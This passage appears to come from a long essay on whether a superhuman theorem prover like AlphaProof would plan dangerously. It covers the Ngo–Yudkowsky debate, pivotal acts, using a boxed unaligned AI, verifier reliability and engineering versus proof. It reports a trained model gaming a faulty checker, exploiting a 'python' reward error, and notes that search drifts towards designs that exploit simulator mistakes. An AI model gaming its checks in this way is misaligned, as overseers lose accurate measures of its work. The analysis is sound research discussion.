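Bob's argument would weaken if people could already write down theorems that matter for alignment. Someone raised this possibility with Yudkowsky in a public question session in March 2022, which MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) had announced. The questioner was thinking of *inner alignment*, the problem of making sure that an AI really pursues the objective its makers trained it on. This looked like a question about the properties of certain functions, which a strong enough prover might settle without knowing anything about people or the universe.

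The questioner offered a sketch of such a theorem:

∃ (f : (A → R) → A) [P(f)]

Here A is a set of possible actions, and a function from A to R gives each action a score. The unknown f takes a scoring function and returns an action, so it is an abstract decision-maker. P is a safety property, such as that f, while running, never creates other optimisers that make it fail at its objective. A proof would show that a safe f exists, and the questioner hoped the proof would also supply one.

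That hope requires more than Alice's oracle provides, since the oracle's verifier prints one digit and people never see the proof. Even a complete proof might not be enough. The proof of the theorem about even numbers gave the number explicitly, as s + t. But standard mathematics also allows proofs that something exists without a method for finding it, and nobody can run an f known only through such a proof.

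One answer in the thread was mainly about P. If P requires f to choose the best action given any correct description of the world, then a suitable f plainly exists, namely argmax, which compares all the scores and picks the highest. Knowing this helps nobody. P could instead require a reasonably good choice within a limited amount of computation. Meeting that requirement would be a real achievement, but people would still have to supply the scores, which would take a usable description of the world, a way to calculate what follows from each action, and a way to judge how good the result is. According to the answer, by the time anyone could write all this down, they would probably have solved alignment and would not need the prover.

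Yudkowsky agreed that the main difficulty was stating the theorem. The questioner had also asked whether the search for a proof might itself be dangerous, which Yudkowsky considered a smaller concern. He asked how anyone would state that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. Anyone who could, he said, would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The questioner replied that a weaker theorem might still help. It could guarantee that an AI would reliably make the strawberries, even though the AI would almost certainly destroy the world in the process. That would not save anyone, but it would solve the problem of making an AI pursue a chosen target at all.

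The less ambitious theorem avoids the hardest part of Yudkowsky's challenge, defining "without destroying the world", but it still requires defining a strawberry on a plate, where the specification gap is already wide. The reply therefore establishes less than the questioner wanted. Proofs could help with the parts of alignment that people can separate from the physical world, but nobody in the exchange had a finished example of such a part.

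Some useful statements are much easier to write. A programmer can state exactly that a program never reads memory it has no right to read, and a prover that could establish this for large programs would make computers much harder to break into. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed extending this approach to general AI by building powerful AIs that provably meet requirements set by humans, using AI for formal verification and for mechanistic interpretability (working out what a neural network computes internally). They argued that no other path guarantees safe, controlled AI. A superhuman prover would be very useful for their plan, but people would still have to write the requirements, and a requirement that an AI do no serious harm is much harder to write than one about memory access.

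*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, proposes using interactive proofs to put a boxed AI to work on mathematically specified problems. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power asks a much stronger prover a series of unpredictable questions, and the prover will almost certainly fail at least one if its claim is false. This could let people trust answers whose full proofs would be too long to check. But someone must still specify the problem mathematically, so the method extends what a verifier can handle without making the theorems easier to find.

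### Whether the argument needs a pivotal act

Bob dismisses two hundred years of mathematics because it wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. His verdict on the oracle depends on requiring an AI to prevent that. The requirement came from Yudkowsky's forecast that the leading groups would soon lose their lead, and he returned to it whenever Ngo described a weaker and safer system. If a rock could save the world, he said, he could build "a very safe rock". *AGI Ruin* uses the example of a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing to stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. An agreement to build only provability oracles wouldn't work either, because humanity lacks the coordination to keep to one kind of AI indefinitely, as *Relevant limited AI* argues.

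Ngo objected that talk of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". He expected people to use the first AIs of this kind to create great wealth and advance science, in a world that would by then take the prospect of AGI much more seriously. One of the possible pivotal acts he named was monitoring AI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without each fearing that the other was racing in secret. Yudkowsky replied that governments would not agree to monitoring strict enough to work, and that AI would contribute little to it anyway.

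Ngo also suggested producing arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to make world leaders hold AI back. Yudkowsky replied that this amounted to superhuman manipulation, about the worst subject for an AI to think about. His objection applies more to arguments than to proofs, because anyone can run a checker on a formal proof, and the prover needs no skill in persuasion. But a leader would also have to believe that the formal statement describes real AI systems, which the checker can't verify.

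In the next conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares said he thought much of the disagreement depended on whether AI that is not yet frightening could end the period of greatest danger. The argument that it could not rests largely on people's failure to find a way. *AGI Ruin* flatly claims that no weak and safe pivotal act exists, and adds that people have looked for one. Yet in the 2022 thread, the answer about P included the remark that nobody seemed to be trying very hard to find a theorem whose proof would make a pivotal act possible. Both can be true, since people may have searched for safe pivotal acts without starting from mathematics. But in that case, their failure is weaker evidence about provers than about other kinds of limited AI.

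The differences between proof and science would remain even with a century to spare, because humans would still have to judge an AI scientist's answers and its experiments would still affect the world. Yudkowsky warned about profitable tasks as well as world-saving ones, and companies have good reason to train AI on the profitable ones whether or not anyone attempts a pivotal act.

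## The view that mathematics is a poor guide to physical engineering

Yudkowsky distinguished science from proof because of what an AI scientist would have to think about, such as hypotheses about the real world and the people who judge its answers. Many scientists and engineers make the same distinction for a more practical reason. A prover can try something, learn at once whether it worked and try again, millions of times. Someone designing a turbine blade or a drug gets far fewer tries, and the results are often unclear. A machine's record in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how well it can design physical things.

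The AI researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's law" states that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it (*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, 2025). Wei counts a task as verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank. Proofs in Lean meet the first four conditions but not the last, because the kernel accepts or rejects a proof without measuring how close a failed one came.

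Wei expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Sceptics infer from the same law that AI will struggle with tasks that are hard to verify. Wei's own example of something hard to verify is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. An essay by jdinkla, *Verifier and nature*, applies the same idea across the sciences. Scientific ideas are tested either by formal proof or against nature, and the difficulty of testing them varies enormously between fields. The essay claims that this difficulty predicts where AI has already transformed a field and where it has stalled.

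### How testing a machine differs from checking a proof

Wei stresses the difference in speed most. He thinks fast iteration is why the digital world has progressed so much faster than the physical one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of self-play. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), Blekhman writes that biologists can wait many months to breed a mouse colony with the right genotype, and that some disease models give no meaningful result until the animals have aged.

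Physical tests are also less reliable than proof checkers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call a proof checker an "oracle verifier" because it never passes a wrong proof, although it can check the wrong statement if someone has formalised the problem badly. A physical test sometimes passes a bad design because instruments drift and samples vary.

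How much this matters depends on the kind of error. The best evidence comes from language models that learn from automatic checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such training and found that random errors mostly slow it down. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), learning proceeds despite such errors if the checker is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. Learning drifts if the two probabilities are equal, and goes backwards if a wrong answer is more likely to pass.

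Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In another reviewed experiment, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and the model's success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Physical tests have similar weaknesses. A rig that loads beams only from above will pass beams that are weak against sideways loads, and an AI that designs beams to pass the test will probably find them, since they need less material.

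A third difference is that Lean's rules are complete and an engineer's are not. Whether a Lean proof is valid depends only on the file and its imports. In *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026), a theoretical physicist points out that a theory can be mathematically sound and describe a coherent universe that isn't ours. Physicists already have elaborate mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity, but no experiment to decide between them.

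Quantum gravity is an extreme case, though, and engineers hardly ever need it. The laws that govern a bridge or a pump are old and well tested. Engineers often don't know how a particular object will behave under those laws, such as how fast a weld will crack after ten years of salt and vibration. An AI can't look this up in a list of axioms, but not knowing it is a much smaller gap than not knowing the laws.

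Failure is also more dangerous in engineering, since a bad bridge can kill people while a bad proof tactic wastes only a little computing time. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was the limiting factor in each round of the self-driving loop. They add that new knowledge in medicine or economic policy will probably require experiments on people and organisations, and that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow these to multiply quickly for the sake of AI development.

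Finally, much engineering knowledge isn't written down where a machine can learn it. Anyone can download Mathlib, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm. Paul Eremenko, whose company P-1 AI wants to automate hardware design, said training data was the reason so few people had tried. In an interview for Sequoia Capital, *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, he gave the example of an engineer who asks what happens if the wing of an Airbus A320 changes by 10 percent. Most of the data that would help with such questions is behind corporate firewalls.

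A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay gave a small example of practical knowledge. Robin, an AI system that looks for new treatments, proposed an experiment on cells taken directly from the retina. The laboratory used a standard cell line instead, because it was available and quicker to work with. Robin could not have learned from the scientific literature what that laboratory had on hand.

Engineering does better than proof on Wei's fifth condition. A wing that produces 3% too little lift is nearly right, and its designer can see which way to adjust it. A proof with one gap, however, gets the same score as nonsense. Each physical test can therefore provide more information than each run of the kernel, though sceptics seldom mention this.

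### Ten million candidates

A made-up example shows why a verifier's accuracy matters as well as its speed. Suppose an AI proposes 10 million candidates, and one in a million is right. An exact verifier passes only the 10 right ones. A verifier that wrongly passes 0.1% of wrong candidates passes those 10 and about 10,000 wrong ones, so only about one in a thousand of the candidates it passes is right.

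In general, if p is the fraction of candidates that are right and f is the probability that a wrong one passes, then the share of passes that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If one candidate in a million is right and the verifier passes one wrong candidate in a thousand, only about 0.1% of the candidates that pass are right. A verifier that makes few mistakes can be nearly useless if good candidates are much rarer than its mistakes. Generating more candidates doesn't help, because a hundred million would yield 100 right passes and 100,000 wrong ones. Stroebl and colleagues found the same limit in programming, where short sets of tests let through incorrect code. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

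The contrast is larger when time is included. 1,000 processors can check 10 million candidates in under three hours at one second per check, while 1,000 test rigs would need about 190 years to test the same number at one week per trial.

These figures assume that the verifier never rejects a good candidate, that its errors are random, and that every candidate gets its own trial. They also assume that nobody uses the result of one trial to choose the next. The outcome changes a great deal when some of these assumptions do:

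| Procedure | Physical trials | Time on 1,000 rigs | Right candidates among the final passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week-long trial per candidate | 10 million | about 190 years | 10 of about 10,010 |
| The same, but each trial takes a day | 10 million | about 27 years | 10 of about 10,010 |
| Better proposals: 10,000 candidates, one in a thousand right | 10,000 | 10 weeks | 10 of about 20 |
| A simulation screens all 10 million, and the survivors get a week-long trial | about 10,010 | about 10 weeks | 10 of about 20 |

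The last row assumes that the simulation also passes 0.1% of bad candidates and that its errors are independent of the physical trial's. If both stages miss the same flaws, the second removes none of the bad candidates that passed the first. The same applies to repeating a trial. Retesting the 10,010 candidates that passed would leave about 10 bad candidates if the errors are independent, but all 10,000 if a fault in the rig causes them.

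Better proposals cut the work as much as the simulation does, and they need no new equipment. An AI that understood the problem well enough to raise the success rate from one in a million to one in a thousand would shorten the work from two lifetimes to a summer. Sceptics can fairly question where the AI would get this understanding, since it would first have to learn from slow, noisy tests.

The least realistic assumption is that nobody learns between trials. At the other extreme, suppose each yes-or-no experiment correctly rules out half of the remaining candidates. Twenty experiments would then cut ten million candidates to about ten, because 2^20 is roughly a million, and a single rig could run them in 20 weeks. Few real problems allow such clean experiments, but good researchers design tests to rule out whole classes of explanation, so the time they need lies somewhere between 20 weeks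 and 190 years, depending mostly on how well they choose their tests.

### What scientists and engineers reported in 2026

Theodoros Galanos leads an AI team at Aurecon, a consultancy whose roughly 4,000 engineers build things like bridges, tunnels and airports. In a talk that Conffab published as *Your AI Can't Engineer (Yet)* (2026), he described giving a language model a simple foundation calculation and every input it needed. The model used a textbook formula instead of the project's own table, and its answer was off by about 20%. In another problem, he left out a walking speed that the calculation required. The model made up a speed without saying so and gave a different answer in each of three attempts.

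Galanos then built a benchmark, ACBench, with 552 tasks from five engineering disciplines, and ran 15 models on it. None scored close enough to perfect for him, and he said that in his field "perfect is a necessity". Firms like his do a few extremely valuable jobs, so they can't make up for mistakes by doing more jobs.

His results are good evidence that models which are strong elsewhere could still fail at routine engineering in mid-2026, though he left out some of the leading models. They are weaker evidence for the sceptics' general claim, because every ACBench task has a program that checks the answer, and Galanos has already used the benchmark's output to train a small model. If Wei is right, AI will master tasks like these sooner than the rest of engineering. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise the popular mathematics and coding benchmarks for missing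 the physically grounded reasoning of engineers, and propose a benchmark of engineering problems with checkable steps.

Physicists' experience with AI has been mixed. Schwartz (2026) describes in *Claude-shaped science* how he stopped pushing Anthropic's model Claude to work like a graduate student and looked for problems that suited it. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* (2026) reports that it computed 30 difficult integrals from particle physics, 15 of them for the first time, and that the project led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. Many results were correct but of little interest until specialists redirected the work, and an ecologist warned Schwartz that one finding would "be met with a shrug".

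Schwartz's explanation is that most of science isn't like mathematics, where people can state a problem fully and check an answer with certainty. Yet his toolkit worked in different fields because the same equations recur in all of them. More of science seems to resemble mathematics than the sceptics' examples suggest, and an AI can be very useful in those areas without using a laboratory.

Checking was slow even in theoretical work. According to Sky News Arabia's report on AI and physics, *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, a researcher had two models choose a topic in high-energy physics and draft a paper. They took hours, and people then spent weeks verifying the calculations. The report also describes an OpenAI model that solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. Where it disagreed with the experts' solutions, the experts sometimes found that they had made the mistake.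 Checking may therefore get faster as models get better at verifying calculations, but people would still need experiments to find out whether the physics is true.

### Slower progress and a different kind of mind

Sceptics draw two conclusions from this, which people often treat as one. One is that AI will advance more slowly in engineering than in mathematics. The other is that an AI good at engineering would need a world model and a kind of planning that a theorem prover lacks.

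Blekhman makes the case for slowness with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction q of a project's time goes on tasks that AI makes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − q) + q/s)

times faster. He supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a biomedical project. Making them a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the total. The rest goes on grants, approvals, recruitment and living cells. Even if AI made half of the work instantaneous, the project would only go twice as fast.

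He also describes a start-up, Capable, which announced a laboratory that gets from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six components is AI for drug design. Most of the speed came from an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and vets on standby. This supports Blekhman's claim about where the delay lies, but it also shows that people can remove some of the delay if they care enough. A capable AI could help them plan how to do it.

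The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against Narayanan and Kapoor, disputing both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Noah Smith expects a golden age of science because AI removes the limit on how many researchers there can be. He writes in Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* (2026) that AI agents could pursue many questions in parallel even if they turn out to be bad at cooperating on one.

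More researchers would not shorten the 190 years if they only proposed candidates, because the rigs are the bottleneck. They would shorten that time if they worked on better theories, better simulations or cheaper rigs. The conclusion that engineering will be slower than proof is therefore well supported, but neither side has shown how much slower.

None of this settles whether a superhuman engineer would have goals about the world. Slow progress could still produce a dangerous machine. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue in the most detail that progress will be slow, don't conclude that a superhuman engineer would have such goals. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

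The case for the second conclusion rests on the difficulty of running trials. A prover can test its ideas quickly and safely, so it can get by with little foresight. An engineer who has to wait a week for each result, and who might destroy the rig, needs to predict what will happen before trying anything. The harder trials are to run, the more useful a good internal model of the physical world is, and training will favour whatever supplies one. Choosing experiments that rule out half the possibilities also requires such a model.

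But the differences the sceptics point to mostly require an AI to model matter. An AI can know how steel fatigues or how a protein folds without knowing anything about the person who can switch it off. Ngo had already argued that contact with the real world comes in degrees, and a system that designs pumps while people run all the tests would be near the harmless end. An AI that also managed the testing would be more worrying, because it would have to reckon with suppliers, technicians and budgets, much like the factory planner in the earlier example. So the differences support the claim that engineers need world models, but they don't by themselves show that engineers need goals of their own or that those models have to include people.

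### Simulation and theory in place of experiments

The most direct reply to the sceptics is that a good simulation makes an engineering problem more like a proof. *Will we survive if AI solves engineering before deception* describes a hypothetical in which physics simulations are powerful enough to make mechanical engineering easy to verify. The scenario is modelled on AlphaEvolve, Google's system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and improves on the best. AlphaEvolve has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of unit size, where a computer can score any answer immediately. A similar search could design machines if the simulator were accurate enough.

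Computing time is one obstacle. If simulating each of the 10 million candidates took an hour, 1,000 processors would need about 14 months. AI models trained to imitate slow simulations may shorten this. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* reports that Samudra, an AI model of the oceans, simulates 1,000 years in a day, compared with 12 for earlier models. A similar speed-up would reduce the 14 months to about five days.

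The investor Martin Casado, who has a background in simulation, thinks the approach can't go far enough. "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe," he said in 2024, in a conversation that Shapira criticises in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*. Shapira takes Casado to mean that a superhuman AI engineer would need too much computing power to be possible. That argument would also rule out human engineers, who have never simulated the universe and design aircraft with models that leave almost everything out. Casado's objection is stronger where small details decide the result, as with turbulence or friction between rough surfaces, because nobody knows in advance which details are safe to leave out.

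An AI that imitates a simulation to save time will also copy its mistakes, and a strong search makes those mistakes matter more. The earlier example assumed that the simulation passes 0.1% of bad designs. That rate might hold for designs that people would think of, but an AI that searches for high scores will drift towards designs that score well only because the simulation is wrong about them. The model that learned to write "python" exploited a faulty checker in the same way. Engineers can limit the damage by building some of the winning designs and correcting the simulation where it disagrees with the tests, though building and testing them brings back some of the delay.

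Theory can save more trials than simulation does. The physicist at Science 2.0 uses general relativity to show that ideas need testing, but the same example shows how few tests a good theory may need. Einstein's equations accounted for the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, without being adjusted to fit it. They also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives. Astronomers checked this during one eclipse in 1919 and have confirmed it many times since with better instruments. Nobody had to test a million theories against observations. An AI that could find theories this good would avoid most of the trials that make engineering look hopeless, although such theories are rare and none has yet replaced the testing of new materials.

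The two replies have opposite consequences for Ngo's question. When people write the simulation, their program contains the knowledge of the world and the AI only has to search it, much as a prover searches proof states. The AI could become a superhuman designer of whatever the program describes and still know nothing about laboratories or the people in them. When a real machine behaves differently from the simulated one, someone must work out why. Progress is limited to human speed if people do that work, but an AI that did it would be doing the kind of science that Yudkowsky considered more dangerous than proof.

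## Whether a narrow proof-search system plans, and over what

Ngo's solver was hypothetical in 2021, but Google DeepMind has since built a system close to it, AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how it works. AlphaProof is a *narrow prover*, meaning that its reinforcement learning and search serve only to find formal proofs. Ngo and Yudkowsky could only guess what such a system predicts and compares when it looks for a proof, but AlphaProof's design shows this fairly directly.

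### Why search needs guidance

If a prover has 32 tactics to choose from at each of 20 steps, and only one sequence works, blind search faces about 10^30 sequences. A prover that has learned to pick the right tactic half the time would get all 20 right with probability (1/2)^20, or about once in a million attempts, which a computer can manage easily. But good guesses alone aren't enough for long proofs. At 100 steps, the same prover would succeed about once in 10^30 attempts, roughly the same odds as blind guessing at 20 steps.

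Detecting early that an attempt has gone wrong helps much more. If the prover could detect after every tactic whether the proof could still be completed, it could find a tactic that works for each step before moving on. The 20-step proof would then take about 40 tries, two per step, instead of a million. No prover can do this perfectly, but even a rough estimate lets it abandon many hopeless attempts.

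Splitting the problem also helps. If the 20 steps consist of two separate halves of ten, each half succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so a prover that can keep one finished half while it works on the other needs roughly 2,000 attempts. Most theorems have more than one proof, so the real odds are better, but they worsen with length in the same way. AlphaProof uses all three kinds of help.

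### How AlphaProof finds a proof

AlphaProof's central component is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, small by the standards of current language models. It takes the proof state as text and outputs a *policy*, which suggests tactics to try, and a *value*, which estimates how far the state is from a finished proof.

Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so the return from a state is minus the number of tactics still needed. A state that needs seven more tactics has a value of −7.

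A tree search then uses both outputs. It starts from the theorem, asks the network for tactics, runs them in Lean and discards those that Lean rejects. Each remaining tactic leads to a new proof state, from which the search can continue. To decide where to look next, it picks the tactic a in state s with the highest score on this formula (which leaves out one adjustable setting):

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

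Q is high if the tactic has led to states that seem close to a finished proof. π is the policy's probability for the tactic, N(s, a) counts how often the search has already tried it, N(s) counts all the tries from that state, and c sets how much weight exploration gets. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried two tactics from a state. The first, with Q = 0.5 and π = 0.6 after eight tries, scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.7. The second, with Q = 0.4 and π = 0.3 after one try, scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.85. The search therefore picks the second tactic, which looks slightly worse but has hardly been explored.

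Many tactics split a goal into parts that must all be proved. A proof by induction, for example, needs a base case and a step from each number to the next. AlphaProof values a split by the number of tactics in its longest part, rather than the total. It therefore values a split into parts that need 2 and 8 tactics at −8, and a split into 5 and 5 at −5, although both need 10 in total. This teaches it to prefer even splits, which also make the search easier. If each guess at a tactic has a one-in-two chance of being right, parts of length 2 and 8 take about 4 + 256 = 260 attempts, while two parts of length 5 take about 64.

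When a goal splits into parts, the search works first on the part that seems hardest. Every part must be proved, so time spent on the easy ones is wasted if the hard one turns out to be impossible.

During a search, AlphaProof can return to any earlier proof state until its budget runs out, whereas a chess program can't take back a move it has played. Hubert and colleagues compare theorem proving to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment.

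### How AlphaProof learns

The network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of publicly available code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate people's tactics from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib. Most of its ability came from the reinforcement learning that followed, which needed far more Lean problems than people had ever written.

DeepMind got AlphaProof's training problems by training Gemini 1.5 Pro, a version of Google's general-purpose language model, to translate problems into Lean. Gemini translated each of about a million ordinary-language problems in several ways, producing about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. The network learned only from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted.

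A program called the matchmaker chose which statements AlphaProof attempted. It prioritised new statements and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and gave more computing time to those it had previously failed to solve. The reward of p(1 − p) for Ngo's setter would have much the same effect, though AlphaProof's problems come from human mathematics and people wrote the rule for choosing them. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

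For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. AlphaProof then trains on these and the original problem in the same way as before. Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two TPU-minutes per problem and 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours. With 500 TPU-days of extra training per problem, it solved 58.3%, which is about 15 percentage points more than with 12 TPU-hours, using a thousand times as much computing.

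In this last stage, the network trains in a loop that DeepMind's engineers wrote. The loop generates the variants and updates the network, and no tactic can start it, extend it or point it at another problem. An outsider might describe this as an AI that improves itself to reach its goal, which sounds like the behaviour people fear, but the network doesn't decide to train.

### What narrow provers have achieved

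At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, and each of its three proofs took two to three days.

AlphaProof also had help from people, who translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean, and from Gemini, which proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof. AlphaProof then had to find out which candidate was right. It quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% of those to another, but only 7% of the wrong answers to the hardest.

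Research problems have been much harder for AlphaProof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research conjectures written in Lean, includes a test set of 100 that mathematicians have settled and another of 100 that were open. AlphaProof proved 48.7% of the settled ones on average and none of the open ones. The open set is a weak basis for comparing systems, since the first runs had modest budgets and two systems based on a general-purpose model also scored zero.

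In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report that their system, AlphaProof Nexus, proved nine of the 353 open statements it attempted from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Gemini 3.1 Pro plans and writes the proofs and calls AlphaProof as a tool, so the system isn't a narrow prover despite its name. AlphaProof's tree search, run alone on the same nine problems, solved none of them.

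The comparison is weaker evidence against AlphaProof than it looks, because the nine problems were the ones the combined system had solved. AlphaProof used tree search alone, and might have done better with days of training on each problem. Two smaller Gemini models also solved none of the nine, so AlphaProof's narrowness may not be why it failed.

A worked example from Tsoukalas and colleagues shows more clearly that AlphaProof could prove small steps but needed another system to choose them. In an attempt on Erdős problem 125, which concerns sums of numbers with restricted digits, Gemini gave AlphaProof several lemmas, and AlphaProof proved all but the one that contained most of the difficulty. Gemini then broke that lemma into smaller ones, and AlphaProof proved them all in under three minutes.

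The same division of labour appears in a well-known success from January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of the first Erdős problem that people recognised as solved by AI alone with no earlier solution in the literature. But Aristotle started from a response by GPT-5.2 Pro, a general-purpose model, so the proof is poor evidence of what a narrow prover can discover by itself.

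Other specialised provers have also fallen behind. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 34 out of 100 for Leanstral 1.5 on FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond, where a general-purpose model reached 90. Ngo expected a prover to go far beyond human level without goals about the world. No narrow prover discussed here has been shown to go that far, at least outside competitions. It may still be possible. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) treats it as an open question whether small models with search can match large general ones when both get the same amount of computing.

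### What a narrow prover knows before it proves anything

AlphaProof's network first learned from public code and mathematical writing, whereas Ngo's solver would ideally learn from formal mathematics alone. Public code contains comments, licences and people's names, as well as programs that start, watch and stop other programs. A network could learn a little from this about computers and the people who run them.

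NanoProof, a small prover that Kripner and Straka built along AlphaProof's lines, trains first on general mathematical text, then on Lean code, and finally on human proofs. They consider this preparation necessary because producing valid and varied tactics is itself difficult. This makes proof harder to learn from scratch than chess. A beginner who plays random legal moves will still finish games and see who won, but random text is rarely a valid tactic, and random tactics rarely complete an interesting proof.

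Many stronger provers start from much broader material. The table uses MiniF2F, a standard set of problems from olympiads and undergraduate courses. Kripner and Straka report most of the figures, and Hubert and colleagues report those for AlphaProof.

| Prover | What its training started from | MiniF2F test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Mathematical text, then Lean code and proofs | 50.8% |
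| AlphaProof, two TPU-minutes per problem | Public code and mathematical text | 96.3% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, a general language model | 86.1% |
| The same, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner | Qwen2.5, plus Gemini | 95.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | A large language model | 88.1% |
| Seed-Prover | A large language model | 99.6% |

These provers used different amounts of computing power and sometimes different corrected versions of the problems, so small differences in their scores mean little. Still, AlphaProof's 96.3% shows that a prover can do very well at competition mathematics without starting from a general-purpose language model. BFS-Prover-V2 gained nine points when Gemini did its planning, which fits the result on problem 125.

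A network can also contain knowledge about computers without using it. During reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's network trained on a mix of 10% Mathlib proofs and 90% its own proofs and disproofs. This training didn't reward knowledge of people or machines, which might have faded or remained in the network unused. Test scores can't show which happened, but there is a stronger reason to think that such knowledge doesn't affect the proofs.

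### What AlphaProof can take into account

When AlphaProof's network chooses tactics, its only input is the text of the current proof state. That text doesn't include who set the problem, how much computing time remains or whether anyone intends to shut the system down. If two runs reach the same proof state and an engineer is about to shut one of them down, the network gives the same probabilities in both, so it can't respond to the threat of shutdown.

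The search program has a little more information. It counts its own attempts, and when two tactics lead to the same state, it keeps one by a fixed rule that favours short text and quick execution. The physical computer enters this calculation only through running time. Tactics can also strain the computer, so DeepMind's engineers put a time limit on each tactic and capped the size of numbers in Lean to keep some calculations from running out of control. A tactic therefore has effects outside the proof, but AlphaProof cannot represent most of them or prefer one to another.

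Within a proof, AlphaProof plans. It works out what several tactics would lead to, estimates how good each result is, and puts more search effort into the best ones. This is consequentialist planning in the sense used in this debate, and it is explicit in the search program, so it can be identified without looking inside the network.

The system's planning method also works outside mathematics. DeepMind adapted the search from AlphaZero, which used one algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, although it trained a separate network for each game. The same method could plan how to build a factory if it had a model of the world in place of Lean, but no amount of practice at searching for proofs would give the system that model.

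Yudkowsky is right that part of what AlphaProof uses would work in other domains. But in his comparison with red and blue cars, a driver of red cars already has everything needed to drive a blue one. AlphaProof would need a model of the new domain, a new set of possible actions and a new network to guide the search. Engineers could add these, but the result would be a different system.

### Outcome pumps and planners

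In a comment on the published transcript of the 2021 debate, a reader suggested that people were using "consequentialist" in two senses. The first is an *outcome pump*, which is anything that reliably brings about a narrow kind of outcome from many starting points. Observers identify one by comparing what it does with what they think could have happened. The second is a consequentialist in the structural sense, which represents possible outcomes in its own model, compares them and picks actions accordingly.

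A competent planner will be an outcome pump as long as its aims are achievable. The reader took MIRI to be claiming the reverse as well, that only such a planner can be an outcome pump. That is false as stated, because a fire reliably turns dry forests into ash without representing ash. The reader thought the claim might hold if limited to outcome pumps that are robust, or that someone can direct at new targets.

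Yudkowsky replied that people should forget the structural definition for now and talk about powerful outcome pumps. "Understand the work before understanding the engines", he wrote. He thought the notion of work, meaning the steering of events into a small target, already contained nearly every important idea. The reader wondered whether people had instead arrived at the scientific concept of work by thinking about particular engines. The history of steam power gives this some support, since engines had been pumping water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot produced a general theory of them.

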